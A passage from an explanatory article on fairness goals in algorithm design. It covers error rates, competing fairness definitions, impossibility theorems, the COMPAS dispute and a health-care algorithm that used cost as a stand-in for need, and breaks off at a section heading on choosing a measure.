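# Fairness goals in algorithm design and reported bias incidents

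## What are an explicit fairness goal and a bias incident?

Banks, courts, employers and welfare offices use algorithms to score people, then use the scores to decide whom to lend to, detain, hire or investigate. When such a system works less well for people of a particular race, sex or age, or treats them worse, this is commonly called algorithmic bias. Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, writes that the subject emerged as an academic field in the late 1990s. The subject reached a wider public in 2016, when ProPublica reported that a widely used American tool for predicting reoffending was biased against racial minorities.

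An explicit fairness goal is a stated aim for how a system should treat people or groups, specific enough that someone could check whether the system meets it. The groups are usually protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex, race or age, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A bias incident is an event in which a system in use led to harm through unequal treatment or outcomes. Fairness goals are presumably meant to prevent such incidents.

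### Scores, thresholds and errors

A hypothetical welfare office uses software to find overpayments. The software gives each claimant a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to have been overpaid, and the office investigates everyone who scores above a threshold of 60. The office runs the system on 100 claimants and later learns which of them were overpaid.

| | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
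|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The system was right about 86 people and wrong about 14. Twelve of the errors were false positives, people who were investigated but had not been overpaid. The other two were false negatives, people whose overpayments the office missed. A higher threshold would generally produce fewer false positives and more false negatives.

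How bad the 12 false positives look depends on what one divides them by:

- The false positive rate is 12 out of the 80 people who had no overpayment, or 15%. This is an innocent claimant's chance of an investigation.
- The false discovery rate is 12 out of the 30 people flagged, or 40%. An investigator would notice this one, since four visits in ten lead nowhere.
- The false positive share is 12 out of all 100 claimants, or 12%.

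The table's totals also give the selection rate, which is the share of people flagged (30%), and the base rate, which is the share who actually have the outcome the system predicts (20%). The office can calculate the selection rate right away, but every other figure in the table requires knowing who really had an overpayment, and organisations often know that for only some people. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, give the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases the defendant.

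A fairness goal compares one of these figures across groups, and the result can depend on which one. In another of their examples, Group A has 10,000 people and Group B has 30,000. Each group has 100 people in jail, of whom 10 in Group A and 30 in Group B are innocent. The false positive share is 0.1% in both groups, so by that measure the courts treat them alike. Yet 10% of Group A's prisoners are innocent, against 30% of Group B's. A fairness goal therefore has to name the rate to be equalised, because "equal errors for both groups" is too vague to check. A designer usually cannot equalise all the rates at once.

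An explicit fairness goal also has to name the right kind of error. As Rodolfa and colleagues point out, false positives are the harmful errors when the decision is a punishment, like jail. When the decision is a benefit, such as a food subsidy, the system harms the people it wrongly leaves out. Hiring is mostly a benefit in this sense.

### Four strengths of goal

Suppose that a retailer buys a tool that scores applicants for store-manager jobs and passes those above a cut-off to interview. The company that supplies the tool is the provider. The retailer, which uses it on people, is the deployer. Between them they could state a fairness goal at any of four strengths:

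1. A published principle. The retailer's website says: "Our hiring technology gives every candidate a fair chance, whatever their sex or race."
2. A named metric with a tolerance. The retailer's policy says that the share of women who reach interview will stay within 3 percentage points of the share of men.
3. A constraint built into training or into the decision rule. The provider trains the model with a penalty that grows as the two shares move apart, and releases no version that breaks the 3-point limit on past applications.
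4. A target monitored in use. Every quarter the retailer counts real applicants and real interviews by sex, and suspends the tool if the gap exceeds 3 points.

Strictly, the principle is not an explicit goal, because nobody could show that the retailer had broken it. It is on the list because anyone counting organisations "with a fairness goal" has to decide whether to include it. The named metric can be checked, but putting it in a policy document does not change the software. The constraint does change the software, but it works on future applications only to the extent that they resemble past ones. Only monitoring covers the people who actually apply. A retailer could monitor a tool that its provider built without a constraint, so the four versions don't always build on one another.

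Birhane's entry lists three places to apply a fairness constraint: the data before training, the training procedure, and the predictions afterwards, for instance by moving thresholds. Rodolfa and colleagues describe a case from their own work of intervening after prediction. A programme had room for 150 people, and among the 150 with the highest scores, the false discovery rate differed widely by age and race. Among the top 1,000, the differences were much smaller, and precision (the share of flagged people whom the model flags correctly) fell relatively little. That suggested a simple rule in which the model picks 1,000 people and 150 of them are drawn by lot.

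### Why removing sex or race is not enough

A simpler idea is to keep the protected trait out of the system, on the theory that a hiring tool can't discriminate by sex if it never learns an applicant's sex.

An algorithm can treat groups differently through proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a trait without naming it. A career break is a proxy for sex, because women take more of them to raise children. A model that learns to mark down career breaks will mark down more women, even if nobody intended it. Alphabetical order can also work as a proxy. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes by surname in 2020. The boards were slow to hire teachers, and classes at the end of the alphabet got theirs last, so children whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The overwhelming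 majority of these children were Chinese-Canadian. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

The proxies are even harder to find and remove in text. Birhane cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models made racist associations about African Americans based on dialect alone.

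Proxies also limit what a common test for discrimination can detect. In one experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of invented résumés that were identical except for the name. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, which is good evidence that employers reacted to the names. But the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* points out that the design held even simple proxies constant, including the applicant's neighbourhood, and so probably understates how much irrelevant traits affect callbacks. A hiring tool could therefore pass a name-swapping test and still reject most applicants from Black neighbourhoods.

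Rodolfa and colleagues recommend measuring the system's performance for each group directly. An organisation that refuses to record sex or race, perhaps in the name of fairness, cannot do this, so it cannot tell whether it meets a goal that compares those groups.

### Disparity, hazard, incident, report

If the provider of the retailer's tool tests it on old applications and finds that it would send 30% of men and 22% of women to interview, the provider has found a disparity, a measured difference between groups. A disparity may or may not be unjust or unlawful.

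How suspicious a disparity looks depends on what else could explain it. *Testing discrimination in practice* recounts a study in which 38 trained testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships, and Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. It is hard to think of anything about a car buyer that would justify this. Job applicants differ in ways that matter for the job, so an 8-point gap in interviews is a reason to look further but does not prove discrimination. The chapter also warns against treating a passed test as proof of fairness.

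If the provider sells the tool anyway, there is now a hazard, meaning harm that could happen. Once the retailer uses the tool and a capable woman misses an interview that a similar man would have got, a bias incident has occurred, even if nobody finds out. If she sues or a newspaper obtains the figures, it becomes a reported incident, meaning one that reached a public record, usually through the press, a lawsuit or a regulator.

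A lopsided result in real use is also not always a bias incident. Stinson supervised a university exam in which the hall for the end of the alphabet held about 80 students with surnames in Z, all but one of them Asian. The exam used the same sorting rule as the Toronto schools, where the pupils lost two weeks of school. But the students in this hall lost nothing, because it had the same decent lighting and sturdy desks as the others.

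Organisations that record AI incidents define them differently, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. They disagree mainly over close calls. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm, including violations of human and labour rights, and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near harms, where something outside the system prevented the harm in time. It normally excludes errors confined to testing, according to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026).

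In the guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study that reports a pattern, without identifying particular events, as an "issue" rather than an incident. This rule is especially awkward for bias, which often comes to light through such studies because rejected applicants see only their own result and can't see a gap that emerges across thousands of decisions.

Deciding whether an incident is about bias also takes some judgement. *AI for All* offers a decision tree for determining whether an incident concerns diversity and inclusion, a somewhat wider category. Almost half of the incidents analysed in the paper did, most often because of discrimination by race, gender or age.

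### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, disparate impact arises when a neutral employment practice disproportionately harms a protected class, as worded in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. EU law makes a similar distinction between direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of the trait, and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot objectively justify it.

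A hiring tool that doesn't use applicants' sex but marks them down for career breaks raises the question of disparate impact under Title VII. The most direct fix would be a lower cut-off score for women, but the same law forbids employers to use different cut-offs by sex or race on employment tests. An American employer can therefore be liable for a gap and still be barred from closing it this way.

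The American position is also shifting. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. By October, a proposal to rescind the agency's decades-old hiring guidelines was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Without such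 tests, nobody can check whether a goal of the second strength or above has been met.

### From goal to report

Between a stated goal and a public record of incidents lie several steps:

stated goal → built system → disparity in use → harm → report

Each step between a fairness goal and its effect on people can fail. The provider may never build what the retailer promised, or may build it around the wrong outcome. Rodolfa and colleagues mention models of reoffending that predict new arrests when the concern is new crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, a model can have equal error rates for arrests and very unequal ones for crimes. They also describe a hypothetical hiring manager who trusts a screening model when it rejects women and overrides it when it rejects men, which creates a gap in the decisions even though the model itself has none. Whether the gap does harm depends,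 as in the exam hall, on what the decision gives or takes away.

The last link, from harm to report, is probably the weakest. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues note in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. They also checked 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds against the companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Nearly all other incidents that become public do so because an outsider noticed them.

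For this reason, a fall in reports doesn't necessarily mean a fall in harm, and the two can even move in opposite directions. A retailer that starts counting interviews by sex may find and disclose previously unseen gaps, which makes its public record worse while its hiring improves. A competitor that publishes a fairness principle but measures nothing can go years without a reported incident.

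## Which definitions of fairness can a designer choose, and why do they conflict?

A designer who wants to treat two groups fairly can choose from at least 21 definitions of fairness, according to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018), a review for the European Commission's research service. Most are variations on a few ideas. When the groups' base rates differ, satisfying one of these ideas usually violates another.

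In the formulas below, Y is 1 if a person actually has the outcome the system is built to predict, and 0 if not. F is 1 if the system flags them and 0 if it doesn't. S is their score, and G is their group, a or b. P(F = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the system flags someone in group a.

### Statistical parity

P(F = 1 | G = a) = P(F = 1 | G = b)

Under statistical parity, the system flags or selects the same share of each group. The moral argument is that merit doesn't differ by sex or race, or that any difference in the records reflects past unfairness that new decisions shouldn't pass on. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this definition well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

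American hiring guidelines include a loose version of demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups), called the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate, that counts as evidence of adverse impact. A tool for hiring store managers that sends 30% of men and 22% of women to interview would fail this test, since 22 is 73% of 30.

The formula's weakness is that it omits Y. A retailer could satisfy the definition by interviewing the best-qualified 30% of men and a random 30% of women. The women would then do worse at interview, which would seem to confirm any prejudice the retailer had against them. Tolan points out that this can also happen by accident, when a model predicts more accurately for one group than for the other.

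Parity can also come from how the data was prepared. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### Equal error rates

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

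P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

The first line requires equal false positive rates and the second equal false negative rates. A designer can require either or both. The moral idea is that neither an innocent person's chance of coming under suspicion nor a qualified person's chance of rejection should depend on their race.

To equalise the rates, though, a designer often has to set different cut-offs for the groups, so two people with the same estimated risk can get different decisions. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop of computer scientists and economists, describes the alternative of using one cut-off for everybody. This holds all individuals to the same standard, but it generally violates the group definitions.

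### Calibration and equal precision

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

Calibration means that people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome, whatever their group. In the strict version, that probability equals the score, so in every group, 30% of people with a score of 30% have the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration is appealing because an official would otherwise have a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

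Equal precision applies the same idea to flags:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b)

Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are correct. Even with a calibrated score, precision can differ between groups, because one group's flagged people may score just above the cut-off and the other's far above it.

Calibration is a weak requirement, because a score can meet it without distinguishing between people in the same group. Suppose that half of the borrowers in one neighbourhood default and a quarter in another. A bank could score everyone's risk of default at 50% or 25% by address alone, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated. Careful borrowers in the first neighbourhood could reasonably object to getting the same score as their riskier neighbours.

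### Individual and counterfactual fairness

The definitions so far compare groups, so a system can satisfy them and still treat a particular person badly. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two people, d is how much they differ in ways that matter for the task, and D is how much the system M differs in its treatment of them. This is close to what a rejected applicant would complain about. But someone has to choose d. For example, a woman with ten years' experience and a two-year career break could be considered similar to a man with ten unbroken years or to a man with eight. The formula doesn't determine which, and most of the moral disagreement is about such questions.

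Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in a 2017 paper of that name. A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of the other group, allowing for everything in their life that would have been different as a result:

P(F(G←a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(F(G←b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

X is the information the system has about the person, and F(G←b) is the flag they would have received if their group had been b. A woman who took a career break might well not have taken one if she had been a man, so a tool that marks down career breaks would probably fail, even if it passed a test that only swapped names. But the definition needs a causal model of how sex or race affects a person's life, and data alone can't show which model is right. Two analysts with different models can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.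 Some people also doubt that it makes sense to ask who a Black defendant would have been if they were white.

### How equal precision leads to unequal errors

The best-known conflict is between equal precision and equal error rates, and it takes only a little algebra to see. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN true cases. If the system misses a share FNR of them, the number it flags correctly is

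true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

Precision is true positives divided by all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones:

false positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The group has (1 − p)N people without the outcome. Dividing the false positives by that number gives the false positive rate:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

Chouldechova's result follows from this identity. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ, because the false positive rate is the only other term in the formula.

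Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of Group A and a quarter of Group B reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags as likely to reoffend do so, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Reoffenders missed | 200 | 100 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 750 |
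| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% |

A harmless person in Group A is three times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in Group B. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, harmless people in Group A serve 3.2 months more on average than those in Group B. The false positive share, the fairness measure Amsterdam chose for a welfare model, is 20% in Group A and 10% in Group B.

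The designer could keep precision at 60% and lower Group A's false positive rate to 13.3%, but the tool would then miss 80% of Group A's reoffenders instead of 40%. The designer could instead give up equal precision. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, precision would be 75% in Group A and 50% in Group B. A judge who noticed that half of Group B's flags were wrong might start to ignore them.

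### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica investigated in 2016, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014, matched them to later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It treated a score of 5 or more as a flag. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* or are calculated from its counts.

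| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared error rates and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, compared precision and concluded that the tool was unbiased, since flags were correct about 60% of the time for both races. The company called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different scores.

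Each side was right by its own measure of fairness. Because the base rates differed (51% and 39%) and precision was nearly equal, some gap in the error rates was unavoidable. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

The denominators are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so in its reply to Northpointe. It wrote that 45% of "higher risk" Black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are actually the shares of defendants who did not reoffend but were labeled higher risk. Among defendants labeled higher risk, the label was wrong for 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white ones, so it was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

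Northpointe's defence works for race but not for sex. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of the women COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men it rated high risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two years but kept 998 reoffenders it should have dropped for the same reason. This error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the precision figures. It did not affect the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and it barely changed the false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

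More fundamentally, the records show arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as non-reoffenders presumably did reoffend, which could distort both sides' figures.

If COMPAS had kept precision (the share of flagged defendants who reoffend) equal across races, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would have meant missing around 70% of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova instead tried changing the cut-offs so that the tool was wrong equally often about both groups. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Judges would then have had to accept that a flag meant something different for each race.

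### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result about scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group, in the strict sense.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions are versions of equal false positive and false negative rates for scores instead of flags. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

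The proof is short enough to run on Groups A and B. Write scores as probabilities, let x be the average score of people who won't reoffend, and let y be the average score of people who will. By the last two conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's scores add up to its number of reoffenders, so

Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 750x + 250y = 250

The first equation simplifies to x + y = 1 and the second to 3x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every reoffender has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many other solutions would work. One is to give everyone the same score, which satisfies all three fairness conditions but doesn't help distinguish reoffenders from everyone else.

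No scoring method avoids this conflict, whether it is more advanced software or a judge estimating risk by hand.

Statistical parity also conflicts with the other definitions. A calibrated score averages 50% in Group A and 25% in Group B, so the averages can't be equal. If a tool flags equal shares of both groups and has equal error rates, its flags are no better than chance. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no useful, imperfect score satisfies any two of statistical parity, equal error rates at all cut-offs, and calibration. Researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s.

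They also prove that passing any finite list of fairness criteria doesn't guarantee that a system is fair. Each criterion compares the groups in one respect, and if the groups' data differ at all, the system would fail some further criterion that compares them in another. This holds even when base rates are equal. The result is perhaps less alarming than it sounds, because nobody would care about many of those further criteria.

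The impossibility theorem rules out exact equality on all the measures at once, but it doesn't rule out improving all of them. For example, a tool with poor data on one group may be badly calibrated for that group and make avoidable errors about it, and better data could help with both.

A designer can also avoid some conflicts by changing the problem. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that it is sometimes possible to calibrate the scores and separately equalise the error rates of the decisions based on them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) adds that people change their behaviour in response to rules, and that under some rules this makes equal error rates and equal precision possible together.

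### How close can a designer get?

Few organisations need exact equality. The retailer's policy, for instance, allowed a difference of 3 percentage points between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly satisfy their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Whether a tolerance like the retailer's avoids the conflict depends on how close "nearly" is.

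Matsui Smola and Smola give an explicit bound on a calibrated score's error. If a designer tolerates a 5-point difference between the groups' average scores, both among people with the outcome and among people without it, the score's average distance from the truth can be at most 5 points divided by the gap in base rates. For Groups A and B the gap is 25 points, so the limit is 0.2. Only a very good predictor could meet that, since giving everyone in Group A a score of 0.5 would be off by 0.5 on average. The gap in the COMPAS data is 12 points, so the limit is about 0.4, which a much weaker predictor could meet. If a predictor meets the limit, the theorem doesn't rule out a suitable score, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

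Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They used a computer to list the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision for two groups. Allowing each measure to differ between the groups by up to 10 percentage points, instead of requiring equality, increased the number of combinations from 3,640 to 199,314. With a 5-point allowance, many combinations were possible as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than about 20 points. Base rates near 50% made more combinations possible.

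They then looked for fair selections in five real datasets:

- For employment in New York, with base rates of 44% for women and 49% for men, they found one at every list length they tried.
- For a Ukrainian-language exam, with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, they found none at any length.
- For diabetes risk, with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, they found one only when the list covered 5–10% of people.

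A designer who also wants fairness for groups defined by a combination of traits, such as Black women, will generally face larger gaps in base rates and have fewer options.

These searches probably make the constraints look easier to meet than they are. The program had everyone's true outcome and only needed to find a set of people that met the constraints, whereas a real model has to choose people before anyone knows the outcomes. Chouldechova's rework of COMPAS is more realistic, and in it equal error rates came with a 10-point gap in precision.

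### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Some philosophers deny that a designer must trade one kind of fairness for another, because they think unequal error rates aren't unfair. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates "does not track anything about fairness". If Long is right, COMPAS's false positive rates of 45% and 23% were not evidence that it was unfair.

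Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) makes a similar argument with coins. In its example, people in two rooms each hold a coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it. A system predicts heads if the printed chance is above 50%. Nobody could predict better, and the predictions don't depend on which room a person is in, so it's hard to see how the predictions could be unfair to the people in either room.

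Suppose Room 1 has twelve coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight with a 12.5% chance, while Room 2 has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. On average, ten coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the system predicts heads for 60% of the coins in Room 1 and 50% in Room 2, which breaks statistical parity. Among the coins that land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 30% in Room 1 and 40% in Room 2. Precision also differs, at 75% and 60%. Calibration still holds, because a coin marked 60% lands heads 60% of the time in either room. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration might be necessary for fairness.

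Error rates depend on who is in a group as well as on how the system treats them. Tolan describes how the police could therefore lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool would score as low risk. In Broward County, arresting about 1,640 more harmless Black people would have brought the Black false positive rate down to the white rate without helping any Black defendant who had been wrongly flagged.

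Deborah Hellman takes the other side in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). In Hellman's view, precision and calibration concern what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. A court that detains people must decide how many harmless people it will hold for each dangerous one it releases. Hellman argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof of it. For COMPAS, that ratio was about 1.5 to 1 for Black defendants (805 false positives and 532 false negatives) and about 0.8 to 1 for white defendants (349 and 461).

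Hellman's ratio can be equal across groups even when their false positive rates differ. In the worked example, the ratio is 1 to 1 in both groups, but the false positive rates are 40% and 13.3%. A designer who accepts Hellman's argument could therefore have both equal precision and equal ratios. Hedden's objection still applies, because the ratio also depends on how risk is spread within each group.

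*People Are Not Coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replies to Hedden that the number on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas a risk score comes from data about other people who resemble the defendant. The dispute is over whether it is fair to judge someone by what similar people did, so Hedden's coin case, in which nobody is judged that way, can't settle it.

This seems right, but it doesn't show that error rates must be equal. A more modest position is that a gap in error rates is a reason to look for a cause. Chouldechova partly investigated the cause of the gap in COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. These factors therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest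 could come from real differences in risk that they miss, or from a questionnaire that overstates the risk associated with Black defendants' circumstances.

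## Who chooses the fairness goal, and how?

To set a fairness goal that can be checked, a team must decide what to predict, which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap to tolerate. Someone must then approve the goal. According to Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, data scientists usually pick the groups and the measure, although the people who know most about the decision are often elsewhere in the organisation or outside it.

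### What to predict

The retailer wants good store managers, but no dataset records directly who is a good manager. Its provider could instead predict supervisors' ratings, sales, or whether a manager stays for a year. As with arrests and crimes, a tool can be fair by one of these measures and unfair by another, for instance if supervisors rate women lower than men for the same work.

The best-known evidence that this choice matters comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that helps hospitals choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and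 the patients' later health records, a combination outsiders rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

The tool did not use race, but at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because the tool predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. The tool predicted this lower spending correctly and so underestimated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons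 for the lower spending, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

Two common fairness checks would have missed this problem. The scores were close to calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. A statistical parity check would have wrongly suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the threshold. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

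They then used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the quantity predicted, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. The last three columns give these patients' share of everyone's costs and illnesses.

| Quantity predicted | Black patients | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions |
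|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. It made the model worse at finding expensive patients but hardly any worse at finding those with avoidable costs, the costs these programmes mainly reduce.

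The study's abstract reports a larger rise in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a model can only predict, so it shows how large the disparity was. The table is a better guide to what a new model could achieve.

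Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Randomly selecting patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, so it doesn't show that a greater number of sick Black patients received help.

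Later work supports the diagnosis. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* tested a method for catching such problems early, using a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 patients. Using cost as the stand-in produced a significant difference between Black and white patients in the high-risk group, but using chronic conditions did not. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost because it reliably measures how much care people use. A team also has to check whether the stand-in relates to the real aim in the same way for every group.

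People with technical training find this step hard. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, lectured 37 graduate students on how design choices cause harm, then asked them, in teams, to define a prediction task and explain what could go wrong. All the students had already taken a machine-learning course. In the team working on organ transplants, some students proposed predicting who should receive an organ, and others proposed predicting who would. A model that learns who would receive an organ will repeat any unfairness in the current system.

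### Which groups to compare

The law lists protected traits, but a team still has to turn them into groups. Obermeyer and colleagues put anyone who identified as Black in the Black group, and put people in the white group only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. They acknowledge that this left them unable to study combinations of identities. Age groups need cut-offs, and a gap between people under and over 40 can disappear if the cut-off moves to 50. In small groups, a few people's results can create or hide a gap.

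The choice of fairness goal sometimes depends on what data is available. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages, so a lender that wants a racial fairness goal for personal loans has to estimate each applicant's race, often from their surname and address. A team that doesn't want to do this may set its goal for sex or age instead.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) points out that employers use automated video interviews and personality games mainly for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres. Any indignity or arbitrariness in these tests therefore falls mostly on people with lower incomes. The usual fairness measures can't detect this disparity because they compare applicants within one system, and applicants for better-paid jobs usually don't have to use it.

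### Which measure

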